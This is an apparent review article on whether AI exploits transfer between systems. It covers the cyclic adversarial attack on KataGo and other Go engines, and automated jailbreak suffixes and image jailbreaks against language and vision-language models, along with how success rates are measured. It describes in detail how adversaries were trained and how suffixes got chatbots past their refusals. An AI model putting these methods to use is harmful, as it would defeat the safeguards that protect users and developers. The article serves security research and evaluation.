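# Transfer of discovered exploits across model versions and independently trained systems

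## What does it mean for an exploit to transfer?

In AI security, an exploit transfers when an attack found on one AI system also works on another system or on a later version of the same one. An exploit is an input or strategy that reliably makes a system fail in a way its ordinary performance would not suggest. For example, a Go engine that beats professionals loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat, or a chatbot that normally refuses dangerous requests answers one when a string of odd characters follows it. Transfer matters because it affects whether an update fixes the flaw and whether running a second system alongside the first adds safety.

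Transfer was first noticed in image classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes how Szegedy and colleagues showed that images altered to fool one model could also fool others. Some of the most closely studied cases since then involve Go engines and language models.

The source is the system on which attackers found the exploit, and the target is another system on which they try it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a direct attack, built on the system it is meant for, from a transfer attack, built on a different one. Most experiments use a frozen system, whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) do not change during the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption because it matches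 the common case of a model that a developer trains once and then deploys. The assumption fits commercial chatbots less well. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) excluded proprietary models from its main analysis partly because the companies could have patched them without notice.

### Go engines and language models

In Go, two players compete for territory by taking turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player removes an opponent's group of stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public engine when Wang and colleagues attacked it, follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier game-playing program. Its neural network has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo chooses its moves by tree search,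 which follows promising lines of play forward and evaluates the positions they reach, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits.

KataGo learns from games against itself (self-play). After each game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual result.

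A win rate against a Go engine is hard to interpret without knowing how many visits the engine used per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits, and they tested it at up to ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won almost every game when KataGo played without search, but only about 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits.

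The adversary is a second engine trained to find such attacks by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required querying the network but not reading its weights. The best-known result is the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets an engine to form a ring of stones and captures the ring before the engine detects the threat.

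In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then, usually, applying preference optimization, which pushes it towards the answers that raters prefer. The model also learns to refuse during post-training, because some of the examples and preferences concern harmful requests, for which the favoured response is to decline. Meade and colleagues found that models that learned to refuse from examples alone were much easier to break than models that also went through preference optimization.

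Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer without necessarily removing the model's ability to give one. Chat systems often pick each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A jailbreak is any input that gets past the refusals. One kind is the adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search and added to a request. The standard search needs the model's weights, so attackers care about transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that attackers can prepare an attack on a model with public weights and immediately use it on a closed one.

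### Three results under one name

The strictest meaning of "transfer" is zero-shot transfer, in which the attacker runs the exploit unchanged on the target, with no further search or training against that target. The attacker needs little access, and the target's owner may get no warning.

An adapted exploit is an old exploit that the attacker has trained further against a new target. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) took an attack that never won against a hardened version of KataGo and trained it to a 92% win rate. This took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Researchers should report the computing power alongside the win rate, because with unlimited training an attacker could find an exploit for almost any engine.

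An exploit can also transfer as a strategy that a person learns and adapts to what the target does, rather than as a fixed list of moves. The person can sometimes carry it out without a computer's help. A Go expert on Wang's team, for example, learned the cyclic attack from game records and beat several engines with it. In language models, the nearest equivalent is a user who hears that a certain kind of role-play weakens refusals and writes a new role-play of that kind for a different chatbot.

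These results can differ widely on a single target. Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a vision transformer, a different kind of network from the convolutional one in KataGo. On their page of game records, *Vision transformer*, the original cyclic attack wins 2.5% of games against this engine (at 512 visits), and a fine-tuned version wins 78% (at 65,536 visits). The page also shows a human expert beating it. Anyone who saw only the 2.5% figure would think the engine was nearly immune.

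The gap arises because two systems can share a weakness without the same attack working on both. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. Many of those predictions are wrong against another engine, so the attack can fail long before a ring forms. The other engine may misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does, even though the original attacker cannot steer the game to one. A failed zero-shot test can therefore mean either that the target lacks the weakness or that this attack does not reach it. The difference matters greatly to a defender, because in the second case a more flexible attacker can still succeed.

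An adversary that succeeds after further training may have found an unrelated flaw, so researchers need to check how the target lost as well as how often. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against a hardened KataGo won by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason, without capturing a ring of stones. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against a newer KataGo, they checked the games and found that it still won by capturing rings.

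The word "universal" also causes confusion. A universal exploit works on many inputs to one system, while a transferable exploit works on other systems, and an attack can have either property without the other. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) uses the terms input-agnostic and model-agnostic, which are harder to mix up. In its experiments, adding a single five-token string to positive reviews cut a model's accuracy at recognising them from 89.2% to 2.4%. This shows that the string is universal, but not whether it would work on a different model. The title of the best-known paper on suffixes, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), lists the two properties separately. Meade and colleagues deny in their title that suffixes are "universal", but they chiefly mean that suffixes do not transfer reliably between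 models. Many of the same suffixes worked well on new requests to the model they were built for.

### Near and distant targets

Transfer is less surprising when the target has more in common with the source, so it helps to order targets by how much they share with it. The closest is a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved further along in the same training run. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports high transfer between image classifiers saved at neighbouring passes through the training data. The next closest is a fine-tuned model, whose developers train the source's weights further, perhaps for a new purpose or to resist a known attack. A new model from the same developer may start from fresh weights, but it is likely to share much of the data and training recipe.

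Independently trained systems are more distant targets than these because they take no weights from the source. They can still have much in common with it. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, for example, are separate engines from KataGo, but all three learned Go through AlphaZero-style self-play. The most distant targets differ in architecture, training method, or both. Tseng's vision-transformer engine has a new architecture but uses the same training method, so it helps separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

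Work on image classifiers ranks transfer in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists three cases from easiest to hardest: transfer to the same architecture trained on other data, to a different architecture trained for the same task, and to a network trained for a different task. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises anyone who tests a defence by transfer to start with a source model as similar to the defended model as possible. An attack from a dissimilar source might fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

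The order is a guide to what to expect, but exploits sometimes transfer poorly even between closely related systems. Wang and colleagues found that adversaries trained against one KataGo checkpoint did worse against another from the same run, even when that second checkpoint was the weaker player. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version.

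### Measuring transfer

The basic quantity is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the failure it aims at. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, builds its measures of transfer from two such rates. If α is the success rate on the source and η the rate at which the same attack prompts succeed on the target, the transfer ratio is

γ = η / α.

A ratio near 1 means the attack works about as well on the target as on the source. Neither η nor γ accounts for how often the target fails without an attack, so an attack that has no effect on the target can appear to transfer.

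In a hypothetical test, an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests on the source and on 20 of the same 100 on the target, a transfer ratio of 0.25. The target also answers 18 of the requests when they are sent without the attack, so the attack added only 2 percentage points, and the ratio doesn't show that a quarter of its effect carried over. With 100 requests, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 4 points, so even the 2-point difference may be noise.

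To avoid counting harmful answers the model would have given anyway, Meade and colleagues subtract the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, and count negative values as zero. They found that, with no attack, the open model Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of a standard set of harmful requests, while Llama 2 7B gave none. A raw success rate of 35% would therefore mean that the suffix had almost no effect on Koala-7B but seriously weakened Llama 2 7B's safeguards.

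A difference between totals doesn't show which requests changed. Two extra failures could mean that the attack unlocked two requests, or that it unlocked ten and spoiled eight that would have worked without it. Research on image classifiers often compares results input by input instead. Under the definition in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), an altered image transfers only if the target's answer differs from its baseline answer to the unaltered image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) takes the images that fooled the source and measures what share of them the target also gets wrong. Because this method filters only on the source's results, it still counts mistakes that the target would have made anyway as transfer.

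A baseline is fair only if it gets as many attempts as the attack. If a model answers a forbidden request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in K independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% at 90 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of repeated attempts on Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful requests. In their main comparison, the unaltered requests had a success rate of zero. When they sent each unaltered request 100 times, the rate rose to 50% under one automated judge and 100% under another that only looked for refusal phrases. If an attacker tries many variants on a target but the baseline gets only one try per request, repeated attempts alone will produce apparent transfer.

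The choice of requests matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large comparison by Chu and colleagues in which models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using dating apps.

The judge can also distort a comparison between source and target, even when it scores both. If it correctly flags a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of failures, the reported rate will average Tα + F(1 − α), where α is now the true success rate on the system being scored. T and F can differ between models because models phrase refusals and half-answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. A gap of that size between source and target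 could be mistaken for a real difference in vulnerability.

In Go, the winner is clear without a judge, but a win rate still has to be compared with a baseline. The cyclic adversary plays ordinary Go at about the level of a novice, and a novice essentially never beats a superhuman engine, so even a win rate of a few percent against an engine with a normal amount of search is a real effect. But Wang and colleagues found that an earlier KataGo checkpoint, playing from its bare network without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. Beating that target would be poor evidence that any particular exploit had transferred.

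## Do attacks found on KataGo work on other Go engines?

The cyclic attack also beats other strong Go engines, but its success rate depends on the attacker. The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won about one game in twenty when played, unchanged, against two other engines. Using the attack by hand, the Go expert on their team beat one of those engines at a setting that normally defeats top professionals.

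### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken their rule that the attacker can query the network but not read its weights, and might have produced a slightly stronger Go player instead of an exploit. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network it played.

A player with random weights loses almost every game against a strong engine, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. The training addressed this in two ways. Like KataGo, the adversary also learned to predict other facts about each game, such as which player would end up owning each point, which it could learn from lost games as well as won ones. It also trained on a curriculum of 28 opponents of rising strength, starting with an early KataGo checkpoint that played without search. Whenever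 the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint, until it reached the strongest network. The opponent's search then grew from 2 visits to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

The adversary's search also had to differ from KataGo's. In ordinary tree search, an engine assumes that its opponent will choose well by the engine's own judgement. An adversary that searched this way would reject any trap that a competent player could see, and the cyclic attack is a trap of that kind. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search therefore queries KataGo's network for its move probabilities and draws a reply at random from them. At its own turns it follows the usual rule and explores the move c with the highest value of

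V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, N(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. Both counts exclude positions where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the second favours plausible moves that the search has barely tried.

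This search treats KataGo as if it played straight from its network, without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply. That version is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the faster one for training and for their main results.

The first adversary trained with this method won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang's team blocked it with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result is still open, then trained a new adversary against the patched engine. This second run gradually produced the cyclic attack. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. It began capturing mainly rings at about 270 million steps, and it took almost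 500 million to set traps deep enough to work against an engine that searched. The whole run used the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, roughly 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo.

### The attack move by move

The liberties of a group of stones are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The expert on Wang's team annotated a typical game, in which the adversary played white and KataGo played black with 1,600 visits.

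The adversary opens so badly that before move 10 KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning it cannot avoid eventual capture. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps later, because KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

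KataGo's stones surround the small group and join up on the far side to form a ring. From move 74, the adversary brings its "dead" stones back into play, and over the next hundred or so moves it surrounds the ring from outside. The ring now has white stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring and win by a wide margin, but it plays elsewhere. Someone who had played for only a few months might find one of the saving moves. After move 189 the ring cannot escape, and the 109 moves that follow make no difference.

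In most games of this kind, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost, and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all ten. In six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that any player with a big lead might make to finish the game. In the other four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring, sometimes because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend, when KataGo was searching too and was about to defend. So the adversary lost some games by mispredicting replies even from the engine it was built for.

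### Results against KataGo

The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million. The 95% interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% may be chance. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

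A novice on the same team nevertheless beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. If the adversary beat KataGo by playing better Go, it would beat amateurs easily, as KataGo does. It loses to them, so it must be winning through a flaw in KataGo's play.

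When the adversary played against people, its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with a correct model of its human opponents.

### The unchanged program against two other engines

Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer on the final versions of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They allowed Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000 rollouts, its measure of search, and they consider both settings superhuman. With the same amount of search, an earlier and weaker ELF OpenGo model had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Both engines also won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, which is a superhuman setting.

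The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). If the games are independent, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 2.7% to 11.6% and 1.2% to 8.0%. These overlap too much to show which engine is more vulnerable, but both lower limits are well above the near-zero win rate expected of a beginner.

These rates are still far below the 97% against KataGo. The extra search that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo used probably doesn't explain the gap, because KataGo still lost 82% of its games at a million visits. A more plausible cause is that the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the engine it was playing. Even against KataGo, it had missed some captures because its predictions ignored its opponent's search.

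The two engines may also handle rings somewhat better than KataGo does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could let the adversary's search query each engine's own network, with no further training. Wang and colleagues report no such run, so both explanations for the low rates remain possible.

Attackers do much better when they train against another engine directly. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues, working concurrently, used a similar method against a privately held replica of AlphaZero. The Timbers adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica's strength at 800 visits is between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. This result shows that a trained adversary can exploit at least one self-play engine other than KataGo. It is weaker evidence that the engines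 share a flaw, because Wang and colleagues do not describe how that adversary won.

### People who learned the strategy

The expert on Wang's team played the attack by hand, following the same steps as the adversary: making an inner group, letting the engine surround it, surrounding the resulting ring, and making the capture certain before the engine defended. The expert also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

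On KGS, the expert won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot then available on the server. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 68% to almost 100%, and even the low end is remarkable for a human. The expert then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and still won every time, though a human professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to any opponent.

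JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo with no connection to Wang's team. These games show that a person can carry out the attack and that it works on a copy of KataGo someone else set up, but they are not evidence about other engines.

The evidence from a different engine is the expert's win over Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, more than twice the search Leela Zero had against the adversary. The expert had placed the inner group by move 61. At move 95, the expert passed up a safe connecting move to pursue the encirclement, which was complete by move 156. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it failed to do so and resigned after move 199. Wang and colleagues don't report how many games the expert played against Leela Zero, so this win can't be converted into a success rate or compared directly with the adversary's 6.1%.

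It makes sense that the strategy would carry over better than the program. The expert did not rely on a fixed model of KataGo, so if Leela Zero answered in an unexpected place, the expert could surround the ring from another direction. The expert was also a far better Go player than the adversary, which may have missed some captures because it played ordinary fights badly. The strategy only requires that the target surround a small group and fail to notice when the ring is in danger.

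However, a win by a person is a looser kind of transfer than a win by the program. Wang and colleagues note, in discussing server rankings, that people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. A person who does this has informally searched for an exploit against the target. Human wins are therefore good evidence that the target has the weakness, but they do not measure how often an old attack works on it at the first attempt.

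In one sentence of their reproducibility statement, Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team had also used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. They name no players there and give no game counts, search settings or game records. Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy in a sentence that also cites no games. The web page *Vision transformer* repeats the longer list. These works share authors, so the repetition adds little independent support.

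| Engine | Original adversary, run unchanged | A person using the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 wins in 132 games at 40,000 visits | Published win by an author at 100,000 visits; wins by others reported without details |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 wins in 142 games at 80,000 rollouts | Wins reported without details |
| Sai | No test reported | Wins reported without details |
| FineArt | No test reported | Wins reported without details |
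| Golaxy | No test reported | Listed as vulnerable, without details |
| Vision-transformer engine | Wins in 2.5% of games at 512 visits | Published win by an author at 65,536 visits |

The thin records matter most for FineArt and Golaxy, which are closed-source. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on an open engine and then use it on a closed one, and wins over these two would be the clearest examples of this. Outsiders also cannot check how independent either engine is of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think both probably follow the same design principles as the open engines. If the makers of a closed engine had trained it on KataGo's games, it would be much more similar to KataGo than its separate name suggests.

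### An engine with a different kind of network

All the engines discussed so far probably use convolutional networks, and that alone could explain the flaw. A convolutional network evaluates each point from a small neighbourhood around it, and information spreads across the board only as it passes through successive layers. A large ring is the kind of shape this design might misjudge, and KataGo's developer has suggested a similar explanation. Tseng and colleagues built their vision-transformer engine to test this idea, because in a vision transformer every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer.

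Earlier Go transformers were trained on games played by humans and by convolutional engines. A network that learns from a convolutional engine's games might copy that engine's blind spots, so its failure would be weak evidence about the architecture. Tseng's team trained their engine from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They report that training the 16-layer network took 563 V100 GPU-days, which is a small fraction of the computing used to train KataGo.

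The engine is weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it matches the best human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The loss followed a complicated opening pattern, known as the flying dagger, that had troubled earlier Go engines. KataGo's developer had addressed this weakness by adding hand-made positions to its training, but Tseng's engine was trained without such positions. The engine won a rematch in which its opponent agreed to avoid the pattern. A second known weakness of Go engines seems to have reappeared in an engine trained without their weights or games.

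The cyclic weakness also reappeared. The unchanged adversary won 2.5% of its games, close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but this test was easier because the new engine used only 512 visits, far fewer than it needs to match the best humans. The sample games in *Vision transformer* also show that the adversary won with little ordinary Go skill. When it captured a ring, it won by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and when it failed, it lost by 261.5 to 337.5, on a board with 361 points.

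The further-trained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though it tended to make smaller inner groups and fill the board more densely. In one game, the engine captured the inner group at move 255, but the adversary moved back into the empty space, set up a new inner group, and captured the ring at move 335.

The extra training behind this second result took about 409 V100 GPU-days, going by the totals that Tseng and colleagues give. That is nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the target, whereas the original attack on KataGo used about a seventh of its target's training compute. The 78% result is therefore good evidence that the new engine has the cyclic weakness, but it does not show that an attacker could exploit the engine with much less compute than its developers used.

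When the Go expert beat this engine at 65,536 visits, the expert began with an inner shape that the original adversary had used in some of its wins against it, so the game also drew on knowledge of this particular target. The expert then made sure the surrounding groups had plenty of liberties. The engine needed to detect the danger early to save the ring, and it did not.

These results show that the flaw does not require a convolutional network, and that an engine can acquire it without learning from the games of KataGo or any other convolutional engine. They do not identify the cause. The new engine was trained in a similar way to KataGo, so AlphaZero-style self-play could be producing the flaw, but so could a broader limitation of deep learning. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another architecture would avoid the problem. They also trained only one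 engine of this strength, so the comparison cannot show whether transformers are generally somewhat more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks.

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects the size of the flaw. Tseng and colleagues summarise work by T.-L. Wu and colleagues (2024) on ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It played better than a convolutional network of similar size and made fewer mistakes on a set of cyclic positions taken from Wang's work, but it remained vulnerable. ResTNet learned from games by humans and convolutional engines, so it may have inherited part of the weakness from them.

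A test on set positions also does not require the adversary to steer the game towards a ring, so it can reveal a weakness but cannot show whether an attacker could reach it in a full game. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to work by Lan and colleagues (2022), who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to a position. The altered input implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which an opponent in a real game could not force it to do.

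## Do adversarial suffixes work on language models they were not built for?

Some adversarial suffixes work on models they were not built for, but success rates range from nearly 90% to zero, depending on the source model, the target model and how researchers count a success. In 2023, suffixes built on small open models got GPT-3.5 to comply with most test requests, but got Claude 2 to comply with almost none. A larger test in 2024 found little or no transfer to several open models trained with preference optimization. In 2026, attack strings built on a small open model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5.

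### One string for many requests and several models

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Until then, people had found most jailbreaks by trying different phrasings by hand. Automated searches had worked poorly on chat models, partly because text, unlike the pixels of an image, cannot be adjusted in tiny steps.

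Zou and colleagues searched for a single string that would work on many requests and several open models. They scored each candidate by its combined effect across all the requests and models. Exploiting a quirk of one model or the wording of one request improves this score only slightly, so the search tends to select strings with a broader effect.

The team ran the search twice on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, with 25 harmful requests, and kept one suffix from each run. A third run added two more open models, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. The team then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered.

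| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
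| At least one of these four strings works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

A single suffix got GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to answer about a third of the requests. Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests even when the team tried every suffix. Zou and colleagues give slightly different figures elsewhere in the paper, such as 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the difference.

Joining the suffixes into one long string worked much better than any single suffix on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Trying the strings one after another raised the success rate on every model, but on GPT-4 they tended to work on the same requests. If the better Vicuna suffix and the mixed suffix had succeeded independently on GPT-4, those two alone would have worked on about 54% of requests, but all four strings together worked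 on only 46.9%.

In the last row, the attack also had up to four attempts per request, while the baseline had one. The team set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the same answer each time, so repeating the bare request would have changed little. Four attempts with random strings would still have been a fairer baseline. PaLM 2's answers varied, and the team counted a success if any of eight answers complied. Its 66% could therefore reflect up to 32 answers per request, so it is not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%.

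Searching longer did not always make a suffix transfer better. In the run on four source models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, apparently because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the source models. The team kept the string that fitted the source models best, so it may have discarded strings from the same runs that would have transferred better.

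### How much did training on ChatGPT conversations matter?

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that this training on another model's outputs, called distillation, may explain why their attack did best on GPT-3.5, since attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. If so, the GPT-3.5 figures are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on an unrelated model.

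The results only partly support this explanation. If the link to ChatGPT were the main cause, GPT-3.5 should stand out most when the suffix comes from Vicuna alone. With that suffix, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 is level with GPT-4 and only slightly higher than on PaLM 2, although PaLM 2 gives eight answers per request, which raises its rate. After the baselines are subtracted, the gain is 32.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is well ahead only with the mixed suffix and the combinations.

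The link to ChatGPT also doesn't obviously explain why success on Claude Instant 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when Guanaco was added to the source models. The higher figure comes from one suffix optimized on both models, and the lower from the better of two optimized on Vicuna alone, so the increase could be due to an unusually effective suffix rather than the choice of source models.

Zou and colleagues propose testing this explanation directly by distilling models from Claude or GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes built on the copies work better on the originals. As a first step, they report that suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes from their other sources. That average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack, which the explanation predicts.

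Meade and colleagues ran something close to the proposed test, though for a different purpose. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies from the chat version to see whether the copy would inherit the chat model's resistance to suffixes. They also generated suffixes on 21 models, including the copy, and tried them on other models. Almost no suffix from any other source worked on the Llama 2 7B chat model, including those from the copy, which had been trained on its replies and shared its pre-training. Distillation is therefore not enough to make suffixes transfer to a resistant target. It may still help against a less resistant one, as GPT-3.5 seems to have been.

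### A test on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues ran their main tests on 13 open chat models. They began with three of the source groups that had worked in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They built three suffixes for each group and reported the average increase in success rate compared with using no suffix.

Suffixes from two of the three groups transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only groups transferred somewhat to Guanaco-7B. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-beta, all of which had gone through preference optimization. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted the suffixes in some of these tests, although its developers had not used preference optimization to train it for safety.

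The suffixes might have failed because the models they were built on were too unlike these targets, so Meade and colleagues next built suffixes on the preference-optimized models themselves, using six single models and three pairs. None produced suffixes that transferred consistently to the other models.

This second result is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because many of the searches failed on their own source model. On Llama 2 13B, two of the three suffixes had no effect. The average gain was 4 points, which implies that the third suffix succeeded on three of the 25 requests. A suffix that barely works on its source model has little effect to transfer. The experiments show that this search has trouble with preference-optimized models, but they don't show how well a strong suffix for one such model would work on another. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours,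 and they do not claim that these models have no transferable suffixes.

The easily broken models, which had learned to refuse from examples alone, could look safe when tested without a suffix. The team made one of them by fine-tuning the base Llama 2 7B on a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in. Without a suffix, this model answered an average of 2.1% of harmful requests across five test sets, not far above the 1.0% for Starling-7B-beta. Yet suffixes built directly on it began to work within the first few steps of the search, and suffixes from other models often transferred to it.

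Transfer was partial even on the easier models. Meade and colleagues consider a gain of about 20 points on a new model substantial, since most of their suffixes gained 50 points or less on the model they were built for.

The two groups of models also differed in developer, data and amount of safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference optimization. GPT-3.5 is also an exception to the pattern. Meade and colleagues class it with the preference-optimized models, but they reproduced the transfer to it reported in the 2023 work. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

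### Images that break only the model they were built for

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) report failures to transfer attacks between models that take an image along with the text of a request. Weak attacks on the source models cannot explain these failures. The team adjusted images until they made a model answer harmful requests, and this worked on every model they attacked, usually in fewer than 500 steps. Each image also worked on requests they had not used to build it.

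Almost none of the images worked on another model. The study covered more than 40 open models, and the team built images against 30 of them one at a time. Images did not transfer better when the source and target shared a language model or an image-processing network. Building one image against eight models at once did not help either. In each of three such groups, the image broke all eight models but none outside the group. By contrast, the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built in 2023 did work on other models, though they were built on just two or four.

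Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for targets close enough to the source for transfer to succeed. They used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how harmful and useful the answers were.

In one test, the source and target began from identical weights and differed only in the target's extra training data. The attack raised the score on the targets from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. In another test, the target was a later checkpoint of the source. Transfer weakened as training went on, and after three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. In a third test, the target began from the same weights but was trained in two stages instead of one, and the image had no effect.

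Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer by attacking eight models very similar to the target. The score came close to its maximum for every target except the one with two-stage training. An outside attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model, but near-copies of a lightly fine-tuned public model are much easier to find or make. The researchers have no formal measure of similarity, so a developer cannot use their results to predict how different a model must be for the attack not to transfer.

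These results concern images, and text may behave differently. But they show that an attack's success on several source models is weak evidence that it will work on another model.

### Why the studies disagree

Meade and colleagues say their findings do not contradict the 2023 results. They repeated part of the original test on open models, using the same 388 requests and the same way of judging answers, and got similar success rates, with higher ones on two models. Most of the disagreement comes from choices about what to test and what to count.

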